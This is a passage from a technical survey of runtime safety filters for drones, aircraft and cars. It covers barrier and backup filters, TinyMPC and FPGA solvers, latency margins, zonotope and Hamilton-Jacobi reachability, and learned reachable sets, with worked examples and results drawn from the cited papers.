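With only two directions of acceleration, the filter can find the nearest safe command by testing every candidate: the original command, the nearest point on each limit's boundary, and each corner where two boundaries meet. Three obstacles and four motor limits give at most 1 + 7 + 21 = 29 candidates, and checking each against all seven limits takes 203 tests. Ten obstacles give up to 106 candidates and 1,484 tests. Because the maximum is known in advance, engineers can calculate a worst-case execution time. Rahmadiansah's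 filter reduces the number of tests by ignoring obstacles whose forbidden circle is more than 3.5 metres away.

General-purpose solvers handle larger problems by improving a guess step by step. The number of steps depends on the situation, so their running time varies.

Sometimes the quadratic program has no solution. In the example above, the corrected command needs 0.5 m/s² on both axes. If the motors can deliver exactly that much, the corrected command is the only safe one, and if they can deliver less, there is no safe command. At 2.5 m/s instead of 2 m/s, the drone would need at least 1.4 m/s² on both axes, nearly three times as much.

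Rahmadiansah simulated a drone flying past three obstacles and varied the drone's acceleration limit. With a limit of 0.75 m/s² or more, the program always had a solution and the drone stayed outside the forbidden circles. With 0.5 m/s², it had no solution at 352 of the recorded instants. At those instants, the simulation sent the main system's command, reduced to what the motors could deliver, and the drone came 1.4 metres inside a forbidden circle. The circles had radii of 1.6 to 1.7 metres, so a real drone would have hit the obstacle.

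The proof that the drone stays safe therefore depends on the program having a solution in every cycle, which Rahmadiansah assumes without proof. Flying more slowly or reacting to obstacles earlier makes failure less likely but does not rule it out.

### Keeping an emergency manoeuvre ready

Backup filters solve this problem by making sure that the vehicle can always carry out one particular emergency manoeuvre. In every cycle, the filter simulates this manoeuvre from the current state and calculates

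h_B = the smaller of (lowest h during the manoeuvre) and (h_end)

where h_end is positive if the manoeuvre ends in a state that the vehicle can keep up safely, such as hovering or flying in a circle. While h_B is not negative, the vehicle has a way out that its motors can carry out. Simulating one manoeuvre is much less work than computing the reachable set, which contains every state the vehicle could be in later.

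The standard backup filter uses these simulated states in a quadratic program, with one constraint for each simulated moment. It also needs gradients, which describe how each simulated state would change if the current state were slightly different. For a vehicle with n state variables, computing the gradients increases the number of equations to solve from n to n + n².

Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, avoided both the quadratic program and the gradients when they built a filter for the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter jet. They considered the gradient calculation too demanding for models with many state variables, and theirs had eight. Their filter blends the pilot's command u₀ with the backup command u_B:

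u = (1 − λ)u₀ + λu_B, with λ = e^(−β × max(0, h_B))

With β = 1, the backup manoeuvre's share is 5% at h_B = 3, 37% at h_B = 1 and 100% at h_B = 0. Both commands are within the control limits, so any blend of them is too. Because the filter doesn't use gradients, it can also combine several safety limits by taking the smallest h. Blending also suited the pilots, because it takes over gradually and leaves them partly in control.

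The team had already tried the method on a quadrotor with 13 state variables, which stopped before a virtual fence from more than 100 km/h. For the jet, the backup manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. In September 2024, the team flew fourteen test scenarios in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot flew the aircraft and deliberately tried to break the limits:

- In the load test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick while the filter kept the commanded load between 0.2 and 4 g.
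- In the altitude test, the pilot tried to climb above 22,700 feet and then to descend below 18,700 feet.
- In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at a virtual fence. The filter turned the jet parallel to it and held it there while the pilot tried to roll towards the fence for about 25 seconds.
- Other tests combined these limits, including one of ten minutes in which the pilot attacked them repeatedly.

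Singletary and colleagues count all fourteen scenarios as successes, although the measured load exceeded its limit by fractions of a g. This happened because the filter limited only the command, and the real aircraft responded less smoothly than the model. Near the altitude limits, the jet bobbed up and down as the pilot and the backup manoeuvre opposed each other. A stronger backup response would have reduced this, but the team preferred to leave the pilot more control.

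The flights show that the method works on a real aircraft, but fourteen scenarios are too few to show that failures are rare. Even if the scenarios were independent and typical of normal use, the result would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19% at 95% confidence. The mathematical guarantee applies to a simplified model that treats the jet as a point and ignores wind.

Van Wijk, Daş and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs*, found a way to calculate the blend instead of tuning it by hand. For each simulated moment i, the filter calculates aᵢ, the safety margin if it follows the main system completely, and bᵢ, the margin it would gain by switching completely to the backup. The share μ of the backup command must satisfy aᵢ + bᵢμ ≥ 0 at every moment, so the smallest safe share is

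μ = the largest value of −aᵢ / bᵢ among the moments with bᵢ > 0, or zero if that is negative

For example, if a is 0.4, −0.3 and −0.2 at three moments and b is 1, 1 and 0.5, the ratios are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.4. The third ratio is the largest, so the backup command gets a share of 40%.

This formula still needs gradient information, but only in two directions: the vehicle's motion under the main system's command and its motion under the backup command. The table gives the number of equations each method must simulate.

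| Method | Equations | Jet with 8 state variables | Drone with 13 state variables | Solver needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blending | n | 8 | 13 | No |
| Closed-form formula | 3n | 24 | 39 | No |
| Backup filter with quadratic program | n + n² | 72 | 182 | Yes |

In a simulation of a jet flying toward a virtual fence, hand-tuned blending made the jet roll from side to side, while the new formula guided it smoothly along the fence. Like blending, the formula can only mix the main and backup commands, so it may miss a safe command closer to the main one. Van Wijk and colleagues have not reported a test on a real aircraft. They point out that certification rules may prevent aircraft from solving large quadratic programs in flight, which would favour a fixed formula even if the computer were fast enough for both.

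### Planning several steps ahead

A predictive filter plans a short sequence of future commands that keeps the vehicle within its limits, with the first command as close as possible to the main system's. It sends that first command and replans in the next cycle. Planning ahead lets it brake early and gently, but makes the quadratic program much larger. For a drone with 12 state variables and four motors, a 20-point plan has 20 × 12 + 19 × 4 = 316 unknowns.

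Alavilli, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *TinyMPC*, describe a solver that handles such problems on a microcontroller. It repeats three steps:

1. Compute the best plan while ignoring the limits.
2. Move every value that breaks a limit to the nearest permitted value.
3. Compare the two versions and adjust the costs so that the next plan comes closer to the permitted one.

The solver stops when the two versions nearly agree. The first step takes the most work, because a general solver has to factorise a large matrix or store the result. TinyMPC assumes that the drone follows a fixed linear model and that the plan is long, which makes the matrices for the first step almost the same at every point of the plan. Engineers can therefore compute one set beforehand and store it.

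On board, the solver multiplies stored matrices by vectors and needs no division or matrix inversion. The work for each point of the plan therefore grows with n² instead of n³, where n is the number of state variables. For 12 variables, that is 144 instead of 1,728. All points share the same matrices, which also saves memory. A 12-by-12 matrix takes 576 bytes at four bytes per number. Solvers of this type often adjust a setting called the penalty during the calculation, which would require new matrices, so TinyMPC stores matrices for several penalty values and switches between them.

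Alavilli and colleagues compared TinyMPC with OSQP, a widely used general solver, on a 600 MHz microcontroller with 512 kilobytes of memory. TinyMPC was up to 8.9 times faster. It needed about 400 kilobytes for a problem with 32 state variables, while OSQP exceeded the available memory on a problem with 16.

They then ran TinyMPC on the flight controller of a 27-gram Crazyflie, where it planned 15 steps ahead 500 times a second. While the drone flew a figure of eight, the solver always finished within seven iterations and in less than the 2 milliseconds available. When the drone had to avoid a moving stick, they lowered the rate to 100 times a second, partly because the solver needs far more iterations when limits switch on and off. The computation therefore takes longest when the vehicle is in danger, as lidar perception does in heavy traffic.

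Mahajan, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Code Generation and Conic Constraints for Model-Predictive Control on Microcontrollers with Conic-TinyMPC*, used an extended version as a safety filter on the same type of drone. The main controller commanded the drone to fly 1.2 metres to each side, but the filter allowed only 0.6 metres. The drone slowed and hovered at the boundary until the commanded path came back inside it. The filter ran 50 times a second with at most 20 iterations each time, and a faster controller followed its plan between updates.

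Capping the solver's iterations lets it finish on time, but the plan it returns may violate the constraints. In a simulated rocket landing, Mahajan and colleagues measured a total violation of the control limits of 0.01 when the solver had 10 milliseconds or more per cycle. With 2 milliseconds, the violation was 4.43, compared with 22.84 for SCS, a competing solver.

Even if a plan stays within the limits, the vehicle may be unable to stay within them after the plan ends. Like a backup manoeuvre, the plan must therefore end in a state that the vehicle can safely maintain.

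Another weakness of TinyMPC is its fixed model of the drone, which is accurate near hovering but becomes less accurate as the drone tilts. *Tiny Learning-Based MPC for Multirotors* (Akbari, Frank and Greeff, 2024) uses a model that handles large tilts and learns the effects of drag and wind from flight data. The controller runs at 100 cycles a second on a 53-gram drone, but it needs a second microcontroller, and the thrust limits hold only with a probability that the designer chooses.

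### A thousand plans a second

*AccelMPC* (Grillo and Plancher, 2026) moved the solver to an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can configure for a specific task. The chip, on a 6-gram board carried by a 35-gram Crazyflie drone, computes a new plan 1,000 times a second. Sending data to the chip and back takes 0.1 milliseconds of each 1-millisecond cycle.

The chip takes about 3.3 microseconds per iteration for each step of the plan, while TinyMPC takes 52.3 microseconds on the flight controller. With a 27-step plan and 9 iterations, the total is 0.8 milliseconds on the chip and 12.7 milliseconds on the flight controller. At 1,000 cycles a second, TinyMPC can complete only two iterations per cycle, even for a 10-step plan.

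These measurements are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. Seven iterations over 15 steps in 2 milliseconds would mean at most 19 microseconds per step in each iteration, but Grillo and Plancher's figure is 52.3. Part of the difference may be that they measured TinyMPC inside the complete flight software, where other tasks compete for the processor. At their speed, the safety filter's 20 iterations over 20 steps would take 21 milliseconds, slightly longer than its control cycle.

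The chip uses 32-bit fixed-point numbers, which need simpler circuits than floating-point numbers. In simulation, this changed the drone's predicted position by at most about a thousandth of a millimetre. The chip always performs the same number of iterations, so its running time never varies. This removes the timing problem, but the plan may still break a limit if there are too few iterations. Grillo and Plancher have not proved that the fixed-point solver respects the limits and leave that to future work.

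AccelMPC served as the drone's normal controller, not as a separate filter, but it had to enforce the same kind of limits. The drone stayed inside a square while tracking a star-shaped path that went outside it, and it avoided boxes that two people moved through its path. External cameras provided the positions of the drone and the boxes to the flight controller. The controller treated each box as a straight boundary with a fixed direction, so only the boundary's distance changed and the stored matrices remained valid.

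The chip uses 6 to 14 times less energy per plan than the flight controller, according to calculations from the chip design. But it finishes each plan much faster, so it draws at least as much power while computing. The figures imply that it draws between one and about two and a half times the flight controller's 0.29 watts, which is more than the 0.1 to 0.2 watts a typical nano-drone has for all its electronics.

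### What delay does to the guarantee

The proofs for barrier and backup filters assume that the filter has the exact current state and updates the command continuously. A real filter uses an old measurement and holds each command until the next cycle. Predictive filters plan in discrete time steps, but they check the limits only at those steps.

In the first example, the filter changed the command to (−0.5, −0.5) m/s², which just met the condition A·u ≥ 4. If this command takes effect 50 milliseconds later, the drone has moved 10 centimetres closer. There, the condition is A·u ≥ 4.8, but the command gives only 3.9, so it no longer meets the safety condition.

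A single late command does not necessarily cause a collision, because the filter can brake harder in the next cycle. Delays are most dangerous near the boundary of a forbidden area. In Rahmadiansah's main simulations, the drone came within a millimetre of the forbidden circles, so in a real flight any delay could put it inside them. Those circles included a 45-centimetre safety margin, which would have to cover both delays and measurement errors.

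Mandaokar and Rinner (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Acceleration Control Barrier Filter for Efficient UAV Obstacle Avoidance*, calculate the margin from its causes. Their filter keeps the distance

R = R₀ + v_max Δ + ½ a_max Δ² + ⅙ j_max H³ + ½ a_obs H²

where R₀ is the combined radius of drone and obstacle, Δ is the latency and H is how far ahead the filter looks. v_max, a_max and j_max are the drone's highest speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), and a_obs is the obstacle's highest acceleration. The table uses illustrative values of 3 m/s, 6 m/s², 20 m/s³ and 2 m/s², with H = 0.3 seconds.

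| Part of the distance | Latency 50 ms | Latency 240 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Combined radius | 0.30 m | 0.30 m |
| Movement during the latency | 0.16 m | 0.89 m |
| Gradual change in the drone's acceleration | 0.09 m | 0.09 m |
| Obstacle's acceleration | 0.09 m | 0.09 m |
| Total | 0.64 m | 1.37 m |

With the longer latency, the drone could no longer fly through a gap that it would pass easily with the shorter one.

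The filter then limits the acceleration towards the obstacle so that the distance is still large enough after H seconds:

acceleration towards the obstacle ≤ (2 / H²) × (D − R − wH − λσ)

D is the current distance, w is the closing speed and σ is the standard deviation of the predicted distance. The factor λ = √((1 − ε) / ε) depends on the accepted risk ε. For a risk of 1%, λ is 9.9, so a standard deviation of 5 centimetres adds 50 centimetres to the margin. If the errors followed a normal distribution, 12 centimetres would be enough. The larger margin holds for any distribution with the same standard deviation, which is what "distributionally robust" means.

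Mandaokar and Rinner divide the total risk among the obstacles. If five obstacles share a risk of 1% equally, each margin grows from 50 centimetres to 1.1 metres. The filter gives near and fast-approaching obstacles a larger share of the risk, so by this formula they get smaller margins than distant ones.

To save time, the filter repeats the simple correction for one obstacle, each time for the limit that the command breaks most, instead of solving a quadratic program. In simulation at 100 cycles a second, this took 31% less computation than a quadratic program and avoided obstacles about as well. The researchers also flew the filter on Crazyflie drones to show that it is feasible. Its guarantee is probabilistic and holds only if the latency and the obstacle's acceleration stay within the assumed values.

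Long delays can make a guarantee unattainable in practice. Lee (2026), in *Aero-VPA*, tested a neural network that flies a drone through simulated forests by commanding its velocity. After a new command, nothing happens for 0.24 seconds, and then the speed approaches the commanded value with a time constant of 0.5 seconds. After a command to stop, the drone therefore travels

v × (0.24 + 0.5) = 0.74v

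or 1 metre at 1.36 m/s and 3.7 metres at 5 m/s. The system's original braking check came with a proof that the drone would stop within the free space its camera had measured. Lee found that the proof does not apply to a drone that responds this slowly.

Lee added a filter, called a shield, that uses barrier limits on velocity. The camera covers only 73 degrees, so the shield stores obstacle positions for 15 seconds and limits the drone's speed in directions outside the camera's view. If the drone gets too close to a stored obstacle, the shield flies it back along its own path. In 180 simulated missions, crashes fell from 72.2% to 22.2%, and successful flights rose from 21.1% to 52.2%. Flights that ran out of time also rose, from 2.8% to 23.3%, so part of the drop in crashes came from drones that stopped making progress.

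The shield has no formal guarantee and can also cause crashes. In a trial of its first version, 10 of 11 crashes happened while the shield was in control, mostly because the drone flew into obstacles beside or behind the camera. Updating the obstacle memory took at most about 3 milliseconds for 95% of images, but that was on a cloud computer with a data-centre graphics processor, not on a drone.

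### Which guarantees survive

The table lists what each simplification preserves and what it gives up. All the entries assume correct sensor data, and all except the fixed linear model assume an accurate model of the vehicle.

| Simplification | Still guaranteed | No longer guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore motor limits | The command meets the limit for one obstacle | The motors can carry out the command |
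| Solve a quadratic program without a backup | Safety as long as a solution exists | A solution exists in every cycle |
| Blend with a backup manoeuvre | Safety within the motor limits | The nearest safe command, smooth flight near the limits |
| Calculate the blend with a formula | Safety within the motor limits | The nearest safe command |
| Use a fixed linear model | The predicted path stays within the limits if the solver finishes | The real vehicle does too |
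| Stop after a fixed number of iterations | A fixed amount of computation | The plan stays within the limits |
| Add a margin for delay | Safety if delays and accelerations stay within the assumed values | Safety if they do not |
| Accept a small risk for each obstacle | A minimum probability of safety | Certainty |

Stopping a solver early is less risky if the filter tests the result before using it. Finding a good command may take hundreds of thousands of operations, but testing one against ten obstacles takes about 40 operations. If the command fails, the vehicle can carry out a backup manoeuvre it has already checked, much as a car can follow the emergency-stop trajectory from the previous step. The processor then needs enough time in every cycle to simulate the backup manoeuvre and run the test, and the solver can use the rest.

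## Can a vehicle compute everywhere it might end up while it moves?

Within a single control cycle, a vehicle can compute a region that contains every place it might reach in the next second or so, if its motion model is simple and the region can be larger than necessary. Engineers call this online reachability analysis. The software starts from the vehicle's current state, allowing for measurement error, encloses all the states that could follow in simple shapes, and checks whether any shape overlaps an obstacle.

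Reachability analysis covers every path that the uncertainty allows, whereas a backup filter simulates a single manoeuvre. If the reachable set touches no obstacle, the vehicle cannot collide within the time covered, as long as the assumptions about its own motion and other road users hold.

### Boxes and zonotopes

Suppose a car steers back towards the centre of its lane. Its distance from the centre is y metres and its sideways speed is w metres per second. Half a second later, a simple model gives

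y_new = y + 0.5w
w_new = −0.5y + 0.5w

The sensors report zero for both, with an error of up to 0.4 either way.

A box stores only the lowest and highest value of each quantity. After one step, y can be at most 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 and w at most 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. The next step starts from this new box, which combines every y with every w, including pairs that cannot occur. For example, a car at y = 0.6 must have started with y and w both at 0.4, so its sideways speed is now zero, but the box also includes a car at y = 0.6 moving outwards at 0.4 metres per second.

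A zonotope keeps track of such connections. It consists of a centre c and a list of vectors called generators, and contains every point

c + α₁g₁ + α₂g₂ + … with each α between −1 and 1

The starting box has the generators (0.4, 0) and (0, 0.4). The model turns them into (0.4, −0.2) and (0.2, 0.2), which describe the sheared and stretched box. Adding the absolute values of the first numbers gives the range of y, again 0.6. The next step turns the generators into (0.3, −0.3) and (0.3, 0), so y stays within 0.6, while the box method already allows 0.8.

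| Time | Range of y with boxes | Range of y with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | ±0.60 m | ±0.60 m |
| 1.0 s | ±0.80 m | ±0.60 m |
| 1.5 s | ±1.05 m | ±0.45 m |
| 2.0 s | ±1.38 m | ±0.23 m |

A car 1.8 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. The box method therefore raises an alarm at 1.5 seconds, although the car is moving towards the centre. The zonotope is exact at these four moments because the model is linear and nothing disturbs the car. A real check must also cover the time between steps, and real vehicles follow curved paths. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that enclosing a curved set adds a little excess at every step, and the excess accumulates.

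### How the work grows

Zonotopes are practical on board because simple formulas give the result of a linear map or of adding two sets, as *Safe Multi-Robot Coordination via VLM-LLM Reasoning and Reachability Analysis* (2026) points out. With n state variables, each step takes about n² multiplications for a box. A zonotope takes about n² for its centre and another n² for each generator. With six variables and six generators, that is 36 multiplications for the box and 252 for the zonotope. Every new disturbance, such as a gust of wind, adds generators, so their number grows until the software merges some of them, which makes the set looser again.

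Tighter shapes take more computation to use as well as to construct. Checking whether two upright boxes in the plane overlap takes four comparisons. A constrained zonotope, whose coefficients α must also satisfy a set of equations, can fit more closely. But according to *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025), even checking whether it contains a given point requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints.

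Other road users multiply the work, because each needs a shape for every time step. In a test in *Fully-Automated Verification of Linear Systems Using Inner- and Outer-Approximations of Reachable Sets* (2022), six vehicles and time steps of a tenth of a second produced 170 forbidden regions. Gruber and Althoff note in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles* that the number of road users at a busy junction can range from a few to more than 100. With 100 road users and 17 time steps, the check needs 1,700 shapes, so it may not finish in time in traffic even if it finishes easily on an empty road.

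### A loose answer first, a tighter one later

An anytime algorithm deals with this by producing a valid answer early and improving it until time runs out. A reachable set is valid if it contains every state the vehicle could reach, even if it also includes some it couldn't.

Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, built a reachability check for a one-tenth-scale racing car. The car has a Jetson TX2 running ordinary Linux, and its main controller issues a command every 50 milliseconds. The check has 25 milliseconds to compute everywhere the car could be over the next second if it held that command. The model's four state variables are the car's two position coordinates, its speed and its heading.

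The first pass divides the second into ten time steps and encloses each in a box. Each later pass halves the step size, which tightens the boxes but takes about twice as long as the pass before. The program starts another pass only if it estimates that the pass will finish before the deadline. If the first pass takes half a millisecond, five passes take 0.5 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15.5 milliseconds. A sixth would take another 16 and miss the deadline, so more than a third of the budget goes unused. On the team's laptop, the program averaged 5.1 passes and 15.4 milliseconds, close to this example.

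On the car, the check took 9 to 10 milliseconds on average. With a budget of 25 milliseconds, no checks were late at 0.5 m/s and 0.03% were late at 1 m/s. With a budget of 10 milliseconds, those shares rose to 0.6% and 1.6%. The car's chip finished sooner than the faster laptop because a pass ends as soon as it finds an overlap, and the car's narrow test track produced many overlaps.

To see whether the check prevents collisions, Musau and colleagues simulated three main controllers at up to 1.5 m/s, each in twelve settings with five one-minute runs per setting. When the check rejected a command, a slow obstacle-avoiding controller took over. Adding up their results gives these totals:

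| Main controller | Runs with a collision, no check | Runs with a collision, with check |
|---|---|---|
| Follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Neural network steering by camera | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

All ten collisions in the last row occurred at 0.5 m/s with two opponents, a setting in which this controller had not collided without the check. The paper does not explain them, but the fallback is a plausible cause. Nobody had verified it, and it drove at no more than 0.3 m/s among opponents moving at 0.5 m/s. Checking much further ahead than one second eliminated the collisions in later runs, but the fallback then drove far more of the time.

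Uncertainty in the car's motion model had a similar effect. In further simulations, the team let the model's constants vary by a given percentage and measured how large the reachable set became and how often the camera network stayed in control. Sizes in the table are relative to the smallest set.

| Uncertainty in the model | Set size, position known exactly | Network in control | Set size, position estimated | Network in control |
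|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 80% | 3.5 | 77% |
| 20% | 5 | 63% | 8 | 58% |
| 45% | 16 | 38% | 842 | 2% |

When the model is poor and the position is estimated, the check still computes a region that contains everywhere the vehicle might end up, but the region is so large that the main system hardly drives at all.

The enclosure is also valid only if the car holds its command for the whole second and its opponents keep their speed and direction. An opponent that brakes at 4 m/s² ends up 2 metres behind its predicted position after one second.

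### Checking plans against every legal move

It is safer to assume that other road users may do anything the traffic rules allow. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee legal safety. The check covers every position that another vehicle could legally reach. Where a sign forbids overtaking, for example, the software can exclude overtaking manoeuvres, which leaves the car more room for its own plan. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) shows how to do this without excluding any legal behaviour.

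This kind of check has run on real cars for over a decade. *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis* (Althoff and Dolan, 2014) demonstrated one in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University. The difficulty since then has been how long the check takes to compute in traffic.

Gruber and Althoff's anytime method uses three models of each road user, starting with the simplest:

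1. The road user can change speed and direction instantly but cannot exceed a maximum speed.
2. Its acceleration is limited too.
3. It also stays in the lanes open to it.

Under the first model, a pedestrian who moves at up to 2 m/s can be anywhere within 3.4 metres of where they started after 1.7 seconds. If the car's path stays clear of that circle, the software stops there. Otherwise it adds the second model and then the third. Each model's set contains every position the pedestrian could actually reach, so the overlap of the sets does too.

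The method also reuses earlier predictions. A prediction of where a cyclist could be at a certain moment still holds in the next cycle, because new measurements can only narrow it down. The software then has to compute only the newest time step. If a road user breaks a rule that the prediction relied on, such as the speed limit, the software must drop that rule and start again, so this check, too, is slower in dangerous moments.

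On one thread of a laptop processor, the method checked the next 1.7 seconds at a junction with three other vehicles in 12 milliseconds, 8 times faster than computing all three models in full. The first model was enough for two of those three vehicles. On a motorway with two other vehicles, the check took 3 milliseconds, which was 47 times faster than computing all three models in full.

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, attach an emergency manoeuvre to every plan, much as a backup filter does. The software finds the last moment on the planned path from which the car can still brake or swerve to safety, whatever legal moves other road users make. It then plans the emergency manoeuvre from that point to a state that stays safe, such as a standstill. If the next plan fails the check, the car keeps to the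 last verified plan.

They tested this in 127 experiments with a BMW 7 Series. To save power and heat, the car's desktop-class processor ran at 1.2 GHz instead of 3.2 GHz. In three of the tests, the car braked for a foam car, swerved around a simulated vehicle that cut in, and swerved around a foam pedestrian. Verification took 13, 26 and 23 milliseconds.

The researchers also recorded four drives by a human through dense traffic near Munich and ran the check on the recordings. Over a five-second horizon, predicting the other traffic took 20.1 milliseconds on average and planning the escape took 16.1, so some runs took longer. On the drive with the most interventions, 101 of 6,157 attempts (1.6%) failed. If that drive lasted 23 minutes, the average for the four, one attempt failed about every 14 seconds, though several failures may belong to the same incident. A failure doesn't necessarily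 lead to a full emergency stop, because the car returns to normal driving as soon as a new plan passes.

Failures are more likely when the escape manoeuvre uses gentler braking. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) explains that comfortable braking takes longer, so the check has to look further ahead, when other road users could be almost anywhere. From 50 km/h, a car stops in 3.5 seconds at 4 m/s², the compromise used in the paper, and in 7 seconds at 2 m/s². The circle a pedestrian could reach has a radius of 7 metres after 3.5 seconds and 14 metres after 7 seconds.

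*SanDRA* (2025) applies the same type of check to a large language model's driving decisions and computes escape manoeuvres in parallel.

### Working backwards from the collision

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability works backward from a collision to find every state from which the vehicle cannot avoid it if the other vehicle moves, or the wind blows, in the worst possible way. The software covers the possible states with a grid and updates a value at every grid point in many small time steps. This takes so much computation that engineers usually do it in advance and store the result.

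*Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver fast enough to repeat the reachability calculation during operation, so the result can account for changes in wind or road grip. Weekly and Bayen ran it on a Jetson AGX Thor.

| Problem | Grid points | Time on the Thor |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, 3 state variables | 41³ = 69,000 | 15 ms |
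| Two vehicles, 3 state variables | 51³ = 133,000 | 29 ms |
| Two vehicles, 3 state variables | 101³ = 1.0 million | 355 ms |
| Pursuit, 4 state variables | 31⁴ = 920,000 | 54 ms |

Each extra state variable multiplies the number of grid points by the number along its axis. Weekly and Bayen regard four variables as the limit, and even then the grid is coarse. With 31 points per axis, points along a 60-metre axis are 2 metres apart. At four bytes per point, a four-variable grid of this size takes 3.7 megabytes, 19 times the memory of the Crazyflie's flight controller. A drone model with 12 variables would need about 8 × 10¹⁷ points at the same number per axis. Power is also a constraint, since the board drew about 31 watts during a related calculation for a simulated fleet of drones.

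A grid gives only an approximation, which approaches the exact set as the points get closer together, though Weekly and Bayen describe the result as a formal guarantee. In the four-variable problem, their set of doomed states was initially about 7% smaller than that of an established program. The difference came from how the two programs treat the edge of the grid and smooth the values, and it nearly vanished once both used the same settings. A set that is too small is dangerous because the check treats some doomed states as safe. Weekly and Bayen advise treating a thin band along the set's boundary as uncertain. They have not yet tested the solver as a safety filter with changing disturbances.

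### Neural networks that predict the set

Another way to save time is to train a neural network on reachable sets that a slower program has computed. *Efficient Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles with Neural Network Operator* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2025) does this for a car model with six state variables, including sideways speed and rate of turn. The network, trained on a million examples, takes the range of each state variable and control input and predicts the ranges one step later.

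The established program took 10.3 seconds per step and the network took 0.1 seconds, about a hundred times less. The network still needs half a second to compute five steps for one vehicle, which is too long for a car that plans every 100 milliseconds. The scale car's box method computed one second ahead in 25 milliseconds on an older embedded computer, although with a simpler model. Much of the network's speed-up therefore reflects how slow the established program was.

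Fan and colleagues found that the network's set covered an average of 98.6% of the correct set of positions after one step and 95.1% after five. Coverage fell because each step starts from the previous prediction, including any errors in it. If the correct set is 4 metres long and the missing 4.9% is all at the front, the prediction ends about 20 centimetres too early, and an obstacle in that strip would not trigger an alarm.

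In 200 simulated cases, the network and the slower program always agreed on whether the situation was safe. If those cases are typical, we can be 95% confident that the two disagree less than 1.5% of the time. But they are most likely to disagree when an obstacle lies close to the edge of the set, and few random cases include such an obstacle.

A bound on the network's error would restore the guarantee. Suppose engineers could prove that, for every input, no edge of the predicted set falls more than ε short of the correct one. The software could then enlarge each prediction by ε and use the enlarged set as the input for the next step:

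next set = network's prediction + a margin of ε on every side

Every set in the chain would then contain all the possible states. With an ε of 5 centimetres, five steps would add at least 25 centimetres to each side. It is hard to prove that the error never exceeds ε, because average coverage on test data does not limit the worst error. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their check may occasionally be wrong because coverage may fall short of 100%.

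### Loose and guaranteed, or tight and estimated?

Fan and colleagues argue that sets guaranteed to contain every possible position, but larger than necessary, overestimate danger, make cars too cautious and can leave them with no permitted plan. Gruber and Althoff take the opposite view, arguing that when computing time runs short, a method that simulates individual futures has to leave out some futures or even some road users, while a set-based method can use a coarser model and still include them all.

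The scale car supports the first argument, because the check rejected over 80% of the gap-seeking controller's commands at 1.5 m/s. The controller's extra collisions suggest that a false alarm can be dangerous if the fallback is poor. The BMW's results support the second argument. More than 98% of attempts in dense traffic passed with its guaranteed sets, and the check took about 36 milliseconds on a slowed-down processor. The results differ partly because the scale car raced on a narrow track and partly because the BMW has a verified escape manoeuvre, which makes a rejection much less risky.

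For a last line of defence, computing a guaranteed set is a better use of the time than estimating one. If the guaranteed set is too large, the car follows an escape it has already checked, but if an estimated set is too small, no later check catches the error. But the guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. Assuming that an opponent keeps its speed gives a 2-metre error, ten times the 20 centimetres missing from the network's set.

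A learned set could be more useful inside the main system, where it could discard plans likely to fail before the guaranteed check examines the rest. None of these experiments compares both kinds of set on the same chip, with the same time and traffic. Weekly and Bayen propose a similar test, in which one robot would use recomputed, stored and learned sets in turn as disturbances change during the mission.

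## Can safe decisions be computed beforehand and stored on board?

Safe decisions can be computed beforehand if a few numbers are enough to describe the situation. Engineers use a large computer to work out the safest command for every combination of those numbers, which may take days, and store the results in a lookup table. The vehicle then only has to read an entry, which takes less computing time but more memory.

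### One value for every state

A Hamilton–Jacobi table, like the one Weekly and Bayen recompute during operation, gives every state x a value V(x). *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) defines V(x) as the closest the vehicle will ever come to an obstacle if it steers as well as possible under worst-case disturbances such as wind. If V(x) is negative, the vehicle cannot avoid a collision.

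Suppose a car drives at 6 m/s towards a wall 6 metres away. If it brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 4.5 metres, so V is 1.5 metres. If a slippery road may reduce its braking to 3 m/s², it needs all 6 metres and V is zero.

To fill the table, the software first sets V(x) at every grid point to l(x), the vehicle's present distance from the obstacle. It then repeats this update until the values settle:

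V(x) = min( l(x), max over u of min over d of V(x′) )

Here u is the vehicle's command, d is the disturbance and x′ is the next state. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that the result also contains a safety margin (the size of V) and the best evasive direction (the one in which V rises fastest). One table works for any number of obstacles of the same kind, but the filter must still find a command that keeps the vehicle safe from all of them at once.

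The drawback is memory. With 100 grid points per variable and four bytes per value, the table grows a hundredfold with each variable.

| State variables | Size of the table | Smallest computer from the first section with enough memory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 kB | Crazyflie flight controller (192 kB) |
| 3 | 4 MB | GAP8 with its external memory (8 MB) |
| 4 | 400 MB | Jetson TX2 (8 GB) |
| 5 | 40 GB | DRIVE AGX Thor (64 GB) |
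| 6 | 4 TB | None |

A coarser grid helps only so much. With 50 points per variable, the six-variable table still takes 63 GB.

### Ways round the memory limit

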